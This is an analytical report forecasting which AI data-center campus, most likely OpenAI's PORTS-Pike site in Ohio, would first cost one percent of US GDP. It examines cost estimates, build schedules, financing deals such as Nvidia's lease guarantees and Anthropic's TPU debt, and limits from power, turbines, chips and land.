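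In an interview carried by WVXU in March, Bernie Moreno, a US senator from Ohio, told the Statehouse News Bureau that the PORTS-Pike project was "fully funded" and "very different" from Intel's chip factories in the same state. Intel broke ground in 2022 and planned to open in 2025, but now expects to open in 2030 or 2031. OpenAI said in August that development of PORTS-Pike depends on financing, which suggests that Moreno's funding claim was premature. Still, PORTS-Pike has an advantage over Intel's project because a customer has already signed for its full planned output.

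### What would PORTS-Pike cost?

The companies have published no itemized cost for the campus. W.Media's *NVIDIA, OpenAI and SB Energy plan 4.25 GW AI Data Center campus* (2026) reports that they gave no overall figure for the data center when they announced the lease. Several large figures have circulated, but they measure different things.

| Sum | What it covers | Per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| $500bn | Son's figure for the whole campus | $62.5bn for 8 GW |
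| $30–40bn | First 800 MW, SoftBank's estimate | $37.5–50bn |
| $10bn | First 800 MW, SB Energy's own investment | $12.5bn |
| $150–200bn | One generation of Nvidia hardware for 4.25 GW | $35–47bn |
| Up to $350bn | Chip purchases that Nvidia might help finance | $44bn, if it fills 8 GW once |
| More than $400bn | SB Energy's contracted future revenue from data centers | not a building cost |
| $105bn | The most that Nvidia could owe under its guarantees | not a building cost |

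Son's $500 billion looks more like a pledge than an estimate. SoftBank, OpenAI and Oracle promised the same amount in January 2025 for Stargate, a program to build data centers in many places, and Son presented the Ohio campus as the same sum spent in one place. His figure may also include the power supply. If so, subtracting $33.3 billion for gas plants and $4.2 billion for transmission lines leaves $462.5 billion, or $58 billion per gigawatt of IT power. This is near the top of the range for current chips, so the total is at least plausible.

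SB Energy's $10 billion for the first 800 megawatts is lower than SoftBank's $30 billion to $40 billion because it leaves out the chips. SB Energy told reporters in March that customers would be involved in sourcing the chips and equipment. Its figure works out to $12.5 billion per gigawatt, within the range of independent estimates of $12 billion to $15 billion for a site without computers. Subtracting the $10 billion from SoftBank's figure leaves $20 billion to $30 billion for computers, or $25 billion to $37.5 billion per gigawatt. Bernstein, Epoch AI, Van Nieuwerburgh and Foxconn put hardware at $20 billion to $32 billion per gigawatt before any conversion to IT power.

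Nvidia's own sales estimate is a better check on the hardware. In *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, Nvidia expects each generation of its systems in the first 4.25 gigawatts to include about 1.5 million GPUs and bring in $150 billion to $200 billion, or $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt. Adding SB Energy's $12.5 billion for the site gives $48 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt. This range includes the central estimate of $50 billion but suggests that it may be slightly low for this campus.

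A seller has reason to give shareholders a large figure, but Nvidia's revenue excludes equipment the tenant buys from other suppliers, so the estimate is not obviously too high.

Nvidia and OpenAI have reportedly discussed financing up to $350 billion of chips over the life of the Ohio project (Lilly, 2026, *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*). At Nvidia's prices, that is about enough to fill the 8-gigawatt campus once. If the total includes replacement chips, the hardware in place at any one time would cost less.

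PORTS-Pike would pass the threshold at any cost above about $40 billion per gigawatt of IT power. The only lower estimates are Epoch AI's estimate for GB200 racks, Bloomberg's estimate, and the estimates for custom chips. A campus that opens from 2028 will not use GB200 racks, and the agreement reserves PORTS-Pike for Nvidia's hardware, which rules out Google's TPUs and OpenAI's own chips. Therefore, only a real fall in Nvidia's prices could keep a completed PORTS-Pike below $322 billion.

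### When would PORTS-Pike pass the threshold?

OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028 and construction to continue through 2032. SoftBank originally aimed for early 2028. Nvidia's first guarantee starts only when a building is complete, which Nvidia now expects in its fiscal year 2029. As Perera points out, that year begins on January 31, 2028, so the first building could open at almost any time in 2028 and still be on schedule.

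NVIDIA expects all nine buildings it backs to enter service between 2028 and 2030. SB Energy would then have two years for the remaining eight, or one building every three months. The table uses that pace for the published schedule and compares it with a slower one, in which two buildings open in mid-2028 and the campus then grows by 1.2 gigawatts a year. Microsoft plans to expand Fairwater at about that rate, and Colossus 2 has grown almost as fast.

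| Cost per GW of IT power | Building that passes $322bn | Published schedule | At 1.2 GW a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60bn | 12th | autumn 2031 | mid-2032 |
| $54bn (central estimate plus gas plants) | 13th | end of 2031 | late 2032 |
| $50bn | 14th | spring 2032 | spring 2033 |
| $44bn | 16th | autumn 2032 | end of 2033 |

The $54 billion row applies if the gas plants stand on the site or next to it. O'Connell's *Pike County Power Plant for Data Center Gets Dec. 10 Hearing* places the first plant, of 1.77 gigawatts, beside the former enrichment works, so its cost would count toward the cluster's. The article also mentions a proposed second plant of up to 5 gigawatts. With 800 megawatts from the existing grid, the two plants would supply about 6.2 gigawatts of IT power at the project's own ratio, enough for thirteen buildings. Later buildings would need more generation.

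The slower pace delays the crossing by only 9 to 15 months, so the forecast doesn't depend on SB Energy building faster than anyone has before. But the company, which has never operated a data center, would still have to sustain close to the record pace for four or five years.

Some descriptions of the project imply an earlier date. WCPO's *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio* reported in October 2026 that the campus would grow to about 8 gigawatts over the next five years, which would mean finishing in late 2031. Nvidia implies an even earlier date by describing its opportunity with OpenAI "through 2030" as 16 gigawatts if it extends its backing to all of PORTS-Pike. Read literally, that would require fifteen buildings in the two and a half years after mid-2028, or 2.8 gigawatts a year. The 2032 date from OpenAI, which will occupy the buildings,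 is easier to believe.

Changes in chip prices would shift the date too, because each building would hold chips bought at the prices of its own year. In the rising case for the cost per gigawatt, the campus would pass the threshold with its eleventh building, in mid-2031. In the falling case, all 17 buildings would cost about $300 billion and the campus would never pass it. If OpenAI replaced the chips in the oldest buildings with more expensive ones before the last building opened, the total would rise only by the difference in price.

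The fixed threshold also understates how much a site would have to cost to pass in 2032. If GDP grows by 5 percent a year, one percent of it will be about $430 billion in 2032. At $50 billion per gigawatt, a complete PORTS-Pike would cost $400 billion and fall short. Including the gas plants would raise the total to $433 billion, or about one percent of GDP.

### Why Hyperion's $50 billion cannot cover 5 gigawatts

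Meta's July 2026 plan for Hyperion is to build 5 gigawatts for more than $50 billion, or about $10 billion per gigawatt. All published estimates for a data center with its computers are much higher. If the 5 gigawatts are facility power, the site would have about 4.2 gigawatts of IT power, and the computers alone would cost about $146 billion at $35 billion per gigawatt.

The stated sum is much closer to the site's cost without computers than with them. At Epoch AI's $12 billion per gigawatt for land, buildings and utility connections, 4.2 gigawatts would cost $50 billion. The site's ownership also supports this reading, because Uptime Institute lists the investment firm Blue Owl beside Meta, and an outside investor's budget may cover buildings that Meta will fill with its own servers. The sum could instead be for an early phase including chips, but it would then pay for about one gigawatt,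 less than the 1.63 gigawatts due by January 2028. "More than $50 billion" could describe a higher total, but not one four or five times as high.

Hyperion is ahead of PORTS-Pike in construction. It should have about twice the power of PORTS-Pike's entire first phase when SB Energy opens the first building there. If Meta then added 1.2 gigawatts a year, Hyperion would reach 5 gigawatts in the autumn of 2030 and might well be the largest cluster in the world at that point. It would cost about $250 billion even if all 5 gigawatts were IT power.

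Higher prices would bring a 5-gigawatt Hyperion close to the threshold. In the rising case, the chips and buildings would cost about $295 billion by late 2030. If gas plants were built on the site at the Ohio price, they would add $22 billion, for a total of $317 billion. Reaching that total would require expensive chips, on-site power and the more generous reading of "5 gigawatts".

Hyperion could pass the threshold before PORTS-Pike if Meta enlarged its current plan. Uptime Institute lists the campus at 7 gigawatts, while Meta gives 5; the higher figure may include extra generation. If Meta built to 6.4 gigawatts of IT power at 1.2 gigawatts a year, it would reach that size at the start of 2032, a few months before PORTS-Pike does on its published schedule. Meta would not need an outside tenant or a new developer, but it would have to keep buying Nvidia's chips or others at a similar price.

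### Abu Dhabi and the sites without tenants

The Abu Dhabi campus is the largest proposed AI site outside North America on Uptime Institute's list. G42, an Emirati AI company, is developing it with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Gulf News reports that half of Stargate's planned 10 gigawatts is being built in the Emirates, but those 5 gigawatts are the campus's full planned capacity and probably more than is now under construction. At $50 billion per gigawatt, the completed campus would cost at most $250 billion, so it would need to grow by more than a quarter to pass the threshold.

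Uptime Institute names an AI company among the backers of only two of the seven campuses it lists, Hyperion and Abu Dhabi. Landowners, power developers and engineering firms back the others. This matters a lot for a forecast of capital cost, because computers make up about 70 percent of it. A developer without a tenant may be able to finance land, power and empty buildings, but the site reaches $322 billion only if someone fills most of it with chips.

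Amarillo would pass the threshold only if much of its IT equipment were installed. As planned, the site is larger than PORTS-Pike, with enough power for about 9 gigawatts of IT equipment, and it would pass with 70 percent of that in place. But buildings and land for all 9 gigawatts, at $15 billion per gigawatt, would cost about $138 billion, less than half of the threshold. Wonder Valley would also need IT equipment to pass, and would have to fill its entire site.

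### How many announcements become data centers?

Uptime Institute expects developers to build half of all proposed data centers above 100 megawatts, and half of those to reach their planned power. Its researchers follow 377 such projects, announced since early 2021, and compare their progress with the original proposals. They conclude that about a quarter of the planned power will come into use.

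The record of older proposals is consistent with this expectation. Of those announced between 2021 and 2024, 12 percent had early phases running by January 2026 and 37 percent were still moving toward a first phase. Another 48 percent were uncertain, delayed or stalled, and developers had canceled 3 percent. Few projects are canceled outright. They are more likely to remain officially active for years, so a list of announcements overstates how many are progressing.

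Developers have also announced capacity faster than anyone could build it. They proposed 36 gigawatts in the three years to 2023, 89 gigawatts in 2024 and 181 gigawatts in 2025. Uptime Institute calculates that the sites proposed in North America would use a third of the continent's electricity if they were all built and ran at full power.

The completion rates describe a spread of outcomes, in which half of the projects are never finished, a quarter stop short and a quarter reach their full size. Whether any announced site passes the threshold therefore depends on whether one that is planned to be large enough reaches its full size. Cutting every site to a quarter of its planned size would misapply the discount. It would leave Amarillo with less than 3 gigawatts and PORTS-Pike with 2, and no announced site would come near the threshold.

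A typical proposal therefore has about a one in four chance of reaching full power. PORTS-Pike could pass with 14 of its 17 buildings, which raises its chance slightly. A lease for the entire campus should raise it further, because many projects in Uptime Institute's data have no such lease. Its size lowers the chance. The average proposal in 2025 was for about 1.4 gigawatts, and most large campuses, unlike PORTS-Pike, can succeed without first building several gigawatts of new power plants.

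Another reason for caution is that SB Energy depends on a single tenant, OpenAI. In its listing papers, the company warns that it could suffer material harm if OpenAI's finances deteriorate. OpenAI is the tenant for all 17 buildings, so a problem there could stop all the later ones at once, and the later ones determine whether the campus passes the threshold.

### The likeliest site and date

PORTS-Pike is the site most likely to be the first to cost one percent of US GDP. It is the only campus large enough to pass the threshold at the central estimate that also has a tenant for its full size, and its agreement with Nvidia excludes the custom chips that would lower its cost. It seems to have about a one-in-three chance of passing $322 billion by the end of 2033, somewhat higher than the completion rates alone would give.

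Its nine guaranteed buildings should not pass the threshold in 2030, because they would have to cost $76 billion per gigawatt to do so. If the later buildings follow on schedule, the site would pass it between mid-2031 and autumn 2032, depending on chip prices. At the pace builders have managed so far, it would pass between mid-2032 and the end of 2033.

These dates are later than May 2030, the date the 16-month doubling time gives for a 6.4-gigawatt cluster. PORTS-Pike and Hyperion should each have less than 5 gigawatts by then. Only a site not yet announced at that size, or a much faster expansion of an existing one, could reach 6.4 gigawatts by May 2030. Hyperion is best placed to expand that fast because Meta already has builders there and can decide by itself to go beyond 5 gigawatts.

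## Who could pay for it?

Amazon or Alphabet could pay for a $322 billion cluster over six years with about a quarter of its current capital spending. OpenAI could not afford one itself. It has leased the Ohio site most likely to pass the threshold first, but other companies have to pay for the buildings and chips. Lenders have been willing to finance such projects for AI developers, mostly on condition that a financially stronger company provides a backstop, a promise to cover part of the lenders' losses if the tenant stops paying.

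### One site against whole budgets

The threshold is $107 billion a year if spread evenly over three years, or $54 billion a year over six. The table compares both annual amounts with capital spending in 2026. The company figures come from the October guidance in Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), and the percentages use the midpoint of each range.

| Spender | 2026 spending ($bn) | Share for a six-year build | Share for a three-year build |
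|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 220 | 24% | 49% |
| Alphabet | 195–205 | 27% | 54% |
| Microsoft | 170 | 32% | 63% |
| Meta | 135–145 | 38% | 77% |
| All four | 720–740 | 7% | 15% |
| All US computing investment, at the first-quarter rate | about 450 | 12% | 24% |

A three-year build would take about half of Amazon's or Alphabet's budget and three-quarters of Meta's, leaving much less for their other sites. A six-year build is closer to what companies already do. Microsoft's planned 1.2 gigawatts a year at Fairwater would cost about $60 billion a year at the central estimate, more than a third of what the company expects to spend in 2026.

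The four companies' capital spending exceeded $210 billion in the third quarter, up 84 percent from a year earlier. At that rate, they spend $322 billion every four and a half months. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports a Bank of America estimate that hyperscalers could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027. One year of a three-year build would take 9 percent of that. These figures include all property and equipment worldwide, such as Amazon's warehouses, so they overstate what is available for AI.

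SpaceX's reported spending plan for 2027 would come close to the threshold in a single year. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion that year on its Colossus data centers in Tennessee. Colossus 2 has probably cost $40 billion to $46 billion so far, which would bring the total to almost exactly $322 billion. But $278 billion would buy 5.6 gigawatts, about five times what any company has added to one campus in a year, and the known expansion of Colossus 2 is only about 0.6 gigawatts. The $278 billion more likely includes other sites, advance payments for chips or the rest of SpaceX's business.

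The last row of the table uses Epoch AI's figure of 1.4 percent of GDP, which includes ordinary computing as well as AI. The figure adds up US data center construction, spending on computers above its 2015–2022 trend, and an estimate of spending on data center networks. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz 2026) gives an earlier version of the estimate, which put the total at 1.5 percent of GDP and the part due to AI at about 0.8 percent. A threshold cluster built over three years would cost a third of a percent of GDP a year, or about two-fifths of that AI investment.

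Company reports give a higher share than national statistics do. *The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom* (Klein 2026) counts about $150 billion of capital spending by the four companies and Oracle in the same quarter, or about 2 percent of US GDP. Some of that money went to sites abroad and to things other than computing.

### Spending has overtaken cash flow

A company can budget more than it has in cash. Epoch AI fitted trends to the filings of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle from mid-2023 to early 2026. Capital spending grew about 70 percent a year, while operating cash flow, the cash a business brings in before any investment, grew about 23 percent. If these trends continued, capital spending would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, and free cash flow, which is what remains after capital spending, would turn negative.

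The results for that quarter fit the forecast. According to Finance.ua, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had combined free cash flow of minus $45.2 billion, compared with plus $36.4 billion a year earlier. Including Microsoft's plus $18.6 billion, the total for the four companies was about minus $27 billion. Epoch's trends implied that free cash flow would turn negative in early 2027 for Alphabet and in the third quarter of 2027 for Meta, but both went negative sooner. The four companies lost almost $900 billion of market value after publishing their results.

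All five companies in Epoch's study remained profitable because accounting rules spread the cost of equipment over its working life. They can also raise money by issuing shares and bonds. Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026) reports that they had raised $255 billion this way by June, more than twice their total for all of 2025. The Decoder puts Alphabet's share sale alone at $85 billion.

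Even Amazon would need some outside money to build a threshold cluster. In the year to March 2026, its operating cash flow was $148.5 billion, according to The Next Web (2026), but its free cash flow was only $1.2 billion. A three-year build would need 72 percent of that operating cash flow, nearly all of which Amazon already spends on other projects. Microsoft has more spare cash. Its third-quarter free cash flow, repeated for a year, would total $74 billion, enough for a six-year build without borrowing.

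### How Anthropic got the use of $50 billion of equipment

Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it would invest $50 billion in US computing infrastructure, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt that other companies have since raised for this purpose.

The larger part is $34.5 billion for more than one gigawatt of Google's TPUs. AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only for this deal, borrows the money, buys the racks of TPUs and leases them to Anthropic, which committed to a five-year lease. The company repays its lenders from the rent, and they can claim the racks if the rent stops.

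Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo lead the group of lenders. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the racks arrive. This keeps the amount they have lent roughly in line with the equipment they could seize.

Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs together with Google, backstops most of the debt. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. It then pays whatever the protected lenders are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. The debt has three parts, or tranches, with different claims on the money.

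| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6bn | 1 point above US Treasury yields | Broadcom's backstop; ahead of B |
| A2 | $24bn | 5.75% | Broadcom's backstop; ahead of B |
| B | $4.5bn | 8.5% | none; last in line |

Lenders in tranche B accept the risk that Anthropic will fail, and in return they earn 2.75 percentage points more interest than lenders in A2. On $24 billion, that difference is $660 million a year. Broadcom's promise accounts for only part of it, because A2 lenders are also repaid before B lenders if there is too little money for everyone.

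The buildings have their own loans. Five project companies borrowed $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of IT capacity. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent the buildings and supply the capacity to Anthropic, while Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At one site, Lake Mariner, the developer TeraWulf's project companies borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75 percent, backed by an initial ten-year lease. Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares in exchange for its backstop. The interest rate is well above A2's, probably because lenders also bear some risk that TeraWulf finishes late.

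These loans allow a rough check on the cost of a site with custom chips. The building debt is $10.6 billion per gigawatt. If the TPUs fill all 1.43 gigawatts, the hardware debt adds $24 billion per gigawatt. The total is then about $35 billion per gigawatt, which matches the custom-chip estimate used for the low end of the cost range. If the TPUs fill only one gigawatt, the total is $45 billion per gigawatt. In either case, the real cost is higher if the owners also put in their own money.

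A threshold cluster would need about six and a half times as much money as Anthropic's whole program, all for one site. Anthropic's lenders have their money spread over five sites, the largest with 430 megawatts, so a failed power connection or a local dispute would affect only one site. Lenders to a single 6.4-gigawatt campus would not have that protection.

### Nvidia's $105 billion commitment in Ohio

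SB Energy needs similar support to build PORTS-Pike because OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating. Nvidia disclosed "multiple residual value guaranties" on leases for the first 4.25 gigawatts in a filing on August 17, 2026. Universal Asset Owners' *NVIDIA capped it at $105bn. The power is 92% gas* (2026) quotes the main terms. A residual value guarantee is a promise that a rented object will still be worth a set amount if the renter leaves. The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings* explains that car leases often include one.

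SB Energy can call on Nvidia if OpenAI becomes insolvent and defaults on a lease, or otherwise fails to make its payments. According to Avcioglu (2026), in *Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee for OpenAI*, Nvidia can then take over the lease, require SB Energy to look for another tenant, start a sale or let the lease end. If a new lease or sale brings in less than the guaranteed minimum value, Nvidia generally pays the difference. Its payments across all the leases cannot exceed $105 billion.

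Suppose the guaranteed minimum for one building is $11 billion. If a buyer paid $6 billion for it, Nvidia would owe the $5 billion difference. If another AI company took over the building on terms worth at least $11 billion, Nvidia would owe nothing.

The guaranteed value covers the costs of the data center, its power and the transmission lines, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap*, which cites the contract attached to Nvidia's quarterly report. It does not cover the chips. Nvidia describes its support as "defined portions of lease and power payments" and a residual-value commitment. That seems broader than The Next Web's reading, in which Nvidia backs the value of the buildings but not what OpenAI owes.

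At $24.7 billion per gigawatt, the cap also looks high for buildings alone. SB Energy estimates $12.5 billion per gigawatt for the site, and power plants and transmission lines would add about $5 billion. The remaining $7 billion could cover interest and the landlord's expected return, since the contract includes a discount rate for calculating that return.

Each guarantee takes effect only when its building is ready and the lease begins. Until then, SB Energy and its lenders bear the risk that the building is late or never finished. The guarantee can last 20 years, but it ends early if OpenAI terminates the lease under its terms or achieves "a satisfactory credit rating". State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026) therefore describes the guarantee as a substitute for a credit rating.

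OpenAI has agreed to repay anything Nvidia pays out. State of AI points out that Nvidia would pay only after OpenAI had failed to pay its rent, and by then OpenAI probably couldn't repay Nvidia either. OpenAI's promise to repay is worth more if it misses payments only temporarily.

The commitment is far larger than Nvidia's earlier guarantees of partners' leases, which had a combined limit of $3.5 billion. Nvidia had considered guaranteeing $250 billion, as Constantin (2026) reported in July in *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*. The price of insurance against a default on Nvidia's bonds then had its largest one-day rise since active trading in it began the previous November, according to Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026). The final cap of $105 billion is less than Nvidia's $115.8 billion of revenue in its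 latest quarter, so having to pay out on the guarantee would hurt the company but probably not ruin it.

The guarantee does little to pay for the chips, the most expensive part of the campus. At $35 billion per gigawatt, the published schedule requires roughly $50 billion of computing hardware a year from 2028 to 2030 and $66 billion a year in 2031 and 2032. Lenders would have to lend one and a half to two times the amount of Anthropic's TPU deal every year for five years.

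### How much would the cluster have to earn?

A threshold cluster would cost its users about $73 billion a year, before staff and repairs. If $225 billion of the $322 billion goes on computing hardware, and the owner repays that part over five years at 6 percent interest, about the average rate on Anthropic's TPU loan, the payments would be $54 billion a year. Repaying the other $97 billion over 20 years at 7.75 percent would add $10 billion a year, and electricity for 7.7 gigawatts would add another $10 billion.

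An AI developer needs much more revenue than that, because it also pays people such as researchers and salespeople, and its investors eventually want a profit. The last column assumes that it can spend half of its revenue on computing.

| Working life of the chips | Yearly cost of the cluster ($bn) | Revenue the developer needs ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 104 | 208 |
| 5 years | 73 | 146 |
| 6 years | 66 | 131 |

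A developer that could spend two-thirds of its revenue on computing would need $110 billion in annual revenue to pay for the cluster, if its chips last five years. Huang's sales argument is that a $50 billion site earns $40 billion a year. At that ratio, a site costing one percent of US GDP would earn about $258 billion a year.

The latest revenue figures for AI developers are run rates, which multiply revenue from a recent month or quarter to give a yearly total. None of the figures below are audited. Epoch AI's study puts Anthropic at more than $47 billion in May 2026 and OpenAI at more than $25 billion in February. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic had passed $65 billion by the end of July. In late September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI near $70 billion.

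OpenAI would therefore need to double its revenue to support one threshold cluster and nothing else, but it would have more than one to support. NVIDIA puts OpenAI's existing and planned commitments at about 12 gigawatts of NVIDIA systems through 2030. At the same yearly cost per gigawatt, OpenAI would need about $270 billion of revenue a year, almost four times the September run rate. Its revenue would have to grow by nearly 40 percent a year until the end of 2030, much more slowly than in 2026 but from a far larger base.

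The gap between revenue and investment looked worse in the spring. In *AI Capex Arms Race*, Dubach cited a calculation by David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia that the industry needed $600 billion a year in revenue to justify its infrastructure spending, compared with actual revenue of $50 billion to $100 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic alone may now have a combined run rate of $135 billion. But investment has also risen, so $600 billion is probably no longer enough.

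### Will money be the limit?

Epoch AI concludes from Anthropic's loans that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of computing. Much of the debt dates from early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped, so lenders were relying on growth that had not yet happened. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone say the TPU loan is the first deal on a platform that should support more than 20 gigawatts through 2028. In August, Nvidia signed memoranda with six large investment firms to raise over $500 billion from outside investors. The memoranda do not oblige anyone to lend, but either the TPU platform or Nvidia's program would be large enough to pay for a threshold cluster.

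The same loans show how much lenders depend on suppliers. Lenders provided only $4.5 billion, about 9 percent of Anthropic's total, without backing from Broadcom or Google. These companies, like Nvidia, profit from the deployments they back. If demand for AI fell sharply, they would lose sales just as lenders called on them to cover defaults. Fortune (2026) reports that investors repeatedly raise this worry about money circulating within the industry.

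Nvidia says that OpenAI will pay the rent, and that other customers could use the Ohio site if it did not. Finding other customers is plausible if OpenAI fails because of its own mistakes. State of AI considers a worse case, in which OpenAI fails while demand is weak everywhere, and Nvidia has to find a tenant for several gigawatts in rural Ohio. Nobody has ever had to find a new tenant for a campus of that size, so there is no earlier price to go by.

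Falling chip values are a separate risk. Futurum's *NVIDIA’s Credit Support Buys Exclusivity at OpenAI’s Ohio Data Center* argues that lenders can judge land, buildings and grid connections over 30 years, but a GPU's value depends on what Nvidia releases next. A dollar has recently bought about 45 percent more computing each year. If that continues, racks that cost $34.5 billion would be worth about $16 billion after two years. If AI XPV Platform repaid its debt in equal yearly payments, it would still owe about $22 billion, which is $5 billion to $6 billion more than the racks would be worth. Broadcom and the tranche B lenders could absorb that loss, but a forced sale in a glut might raise much less than $16 billion.

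So far, old chips have held their value better than this calculation suggests, as the rise in rents for Hopper chips shows. In sponsored content on The Information, Nick Robbins of the cloud company CoreWeave claimed that even Nvidia's older V100 and A100 chips still earn strong returns. CoreWeave borrows to buy such chips and rents them out, so it has an interest in long chip lifetimes. The rise in rents is better evidence, but it happened during a shortage, and lenders need to know how much the chips will be worth when demand is weak.

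For the next year or two, Epoch's view seems right. But a site that passes the threshold in 2031 or 2032 needs lenders to keep lending for much longer, and because they release money in stages, they can stop partway. Microsoft or Alphabet could keep building through a bad year for credit by using operating cash flow and delaying other sites. SB Energy and OpenAI have no comparable source of cash, and Nvidia's guarantee doesn't cover the later buildings.

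## What could delay such a site or split it among several places?

Electric power is the most likely cause of delay, because a large gas turbine ordered today may not arrive until 2031. Permitting is the next most likely cause, since several states with large planned campuses have elected governors who want to pause construction. A builder can partly avoid both problems by splitting capacity among several sites, and its total spending could then pass one percent of GDP without any single cluster costing that much.

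The quantities below are for a site with 7 gigawatts of IT power, which would cost about $350 billion at the central estimate.

### Finding 8 to 10 gigawatts

Seven gigawatts of IT power requires 8.4 gigawatts of facility power at an efficient site and 9.8 at a less efficient one. According to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study, even a 5-gigawatt cluster would use more electricity than London does on average. The 8.4-gigawatt site would add about 9 percent to Texas's record demand of roughly 90 gigawatts.

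New data centers in the United States usually wait one to three years for a grid connection, and up to seven in northern Virginia. A site this large would also require new power plants, which wait in a separate queue. In 2024, the median new plant waited 30 months for permission to connect and took another 35 to start operating. At that pace, a plant whose owner applied in December 2026 would start operating in the spring of 2032.

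The equipment that delivers power is scarce too. Large transformers, which raise and lower the voltage at each end of a power line, take more than two years to arrive on average and can take up to five, compared with one year before the pandemic. Manufacturers make each one to order and are short of skilled workers. The US also built about 700 miles of new transmission lines a year from 2017 to 2021, down from 2,000 a year in the previous five years.

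Many developers therefore generate power on site with gas, which can let a site open a year or more sooner. Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider this practical for sites of a few hundred megawatts but difficult for several gigawatts, because contractors have little experience at that scale and an off-grid plant needs a lot of spare capacity to be reliable. The turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Tennessee produce about 460 megawatts. The gas plants planned for PORTS-Pike, SB Energy's campus in Ohio, would produce 20 times as much.

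Turbines are also hard to get. GE Vernova, one of the largest makers, had 116 gigawatts under contract in July, counting firm orders and paid reservations (GE Vernova, 2026). It shipped 3 gigawatts that quarter and signed contracts for 20. Jaffe (2026) reports that GE Vernova's deliveries now run into 2031, and that Siemens Energy has a backlog of 69 gigawatts and Mitsubishi has a backlog of 35 gigawatts for its largest models.

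GE Vernova's expansion plans are consistent with that date. Arkolith's *GE Vernova's 116 GW Backlog Tests AI Power Demand* gives planned production rates of 20 gigawatts a year from the third quarter of 2026, 24 in 2028 and 30 in 2030. If output rises steadily between those years, the company will make about 113 gigawatts by the end of 2030, which is about what it has already sold. An order for 10 gigawatts would take up half a year's production at the current target rate.

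PORTS-Pike would open in stages, so it wouldn't need all of its turbines at once. Its two planned gas plants and the existing grid could supply thirteen buildings, but at the central estimate it needs fourteen to pass the threshold. The fourteenth is due in spring 2032, and turbines ordered for it now would arrive barely in time. Unless SoftBank has already reserved turbines, waiting another year to order them would probably delay when the campus passes the threshold.

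Builders have good reason to pay for speed. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' financial model, opening a year late costs a 100-megawatt US data center $543 million over its life, while doubling the price of its electricity costs $441 million. Scaled up to this site, the loss from a year's delay would be roughly $38 billion to $46 billion. The model assumes that customers will pay high prices for computing, so the loss would be smaller in a weak market.

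### Chips, memory, land and workers

The site would hold about 25,000 Vera Rubin racks if Foxconn's figure of 3,557 racks per gigawatt refers to IT power alone, or 30,000 if it includes cooling.

The site's share of world chip output depends on annual sales, which have to be worked out from cumulative totals. Epoch AI estimated that customers had received about 15 million H100-equivalents by late 2025. The computing capacity sold each quarter has been growing about 150 percent a year, so the latest year's sales should make up about 60 percent of that total (1 − 1/2.5), or 9 million. Another year of the same growth would bring annual sales to about 22 million in 2026.

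Filled with GB300 racks, the site would have about 9 million H100-equivalents, which is all of the world's 2025 output of AI chips or about 40 percent of 2026's. The share is similar in dollars, since $245 billion of hardware is a little more than two quarters of Nvidia's revenue at its latest level. But nobody would fill the site in one year. Filling it over five years would take 8 percent of annual output even if production stayed at its 2026 level, which seems manageable for a customer that Nvidia wants to supply.

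Memory is in shorter supply. At $2 million to $3.2 million of memory and storage per rack, 30,000 racks would contain $60 billion to $96 billion worth, or $12 billion to $19 billion a year over five years. A customer buying complete racks benefits from Nvidia's multiyear memory agreements, so the shortage is more likely to raise the customer's costs than to delay the site. A company using its own chips would have to secure the memory itself.

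Land is easier to find. PORTS-Pike has 3,700 acres at the old enrichment plant, plus some private land, for 8 gigawatts. SpaceX plans a $24 billion gas-powered data center on 444 acres at Starbase in south Texas, according to La Nación's *Antes de que asuma Hinojosa*. At the central cost estimate plus the cost of gas plants, $24 billion buys about 0.44 gigawatts, so the Starbase project would use roughly 1,000 acres per gigawatt. At the densities of these two projects, a 7-gigawatt site would need about 3,000 to 7,000 acres, the size of a few large farms.

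Construction workers may be harder to find in a rural county. Even in the city of Abilene, Texas, rents have risen nearly 50 percent, according to Kern (2026) in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*. The Stargate campus there has eight buildings and less than one gigawatt of IT power. The campus may not have caused the whole rise, but a site eight times as large would need housing for many more people.

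### How long seven gigawatts would take

In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated the time from the start of construction to the first gigawatt of facility power at 1 to 3.6 years. It treats the first visible land clearing as the start of construction. If it has no other evidence of when a building began operating, it assumes this happened 150 days after the roof was completed.

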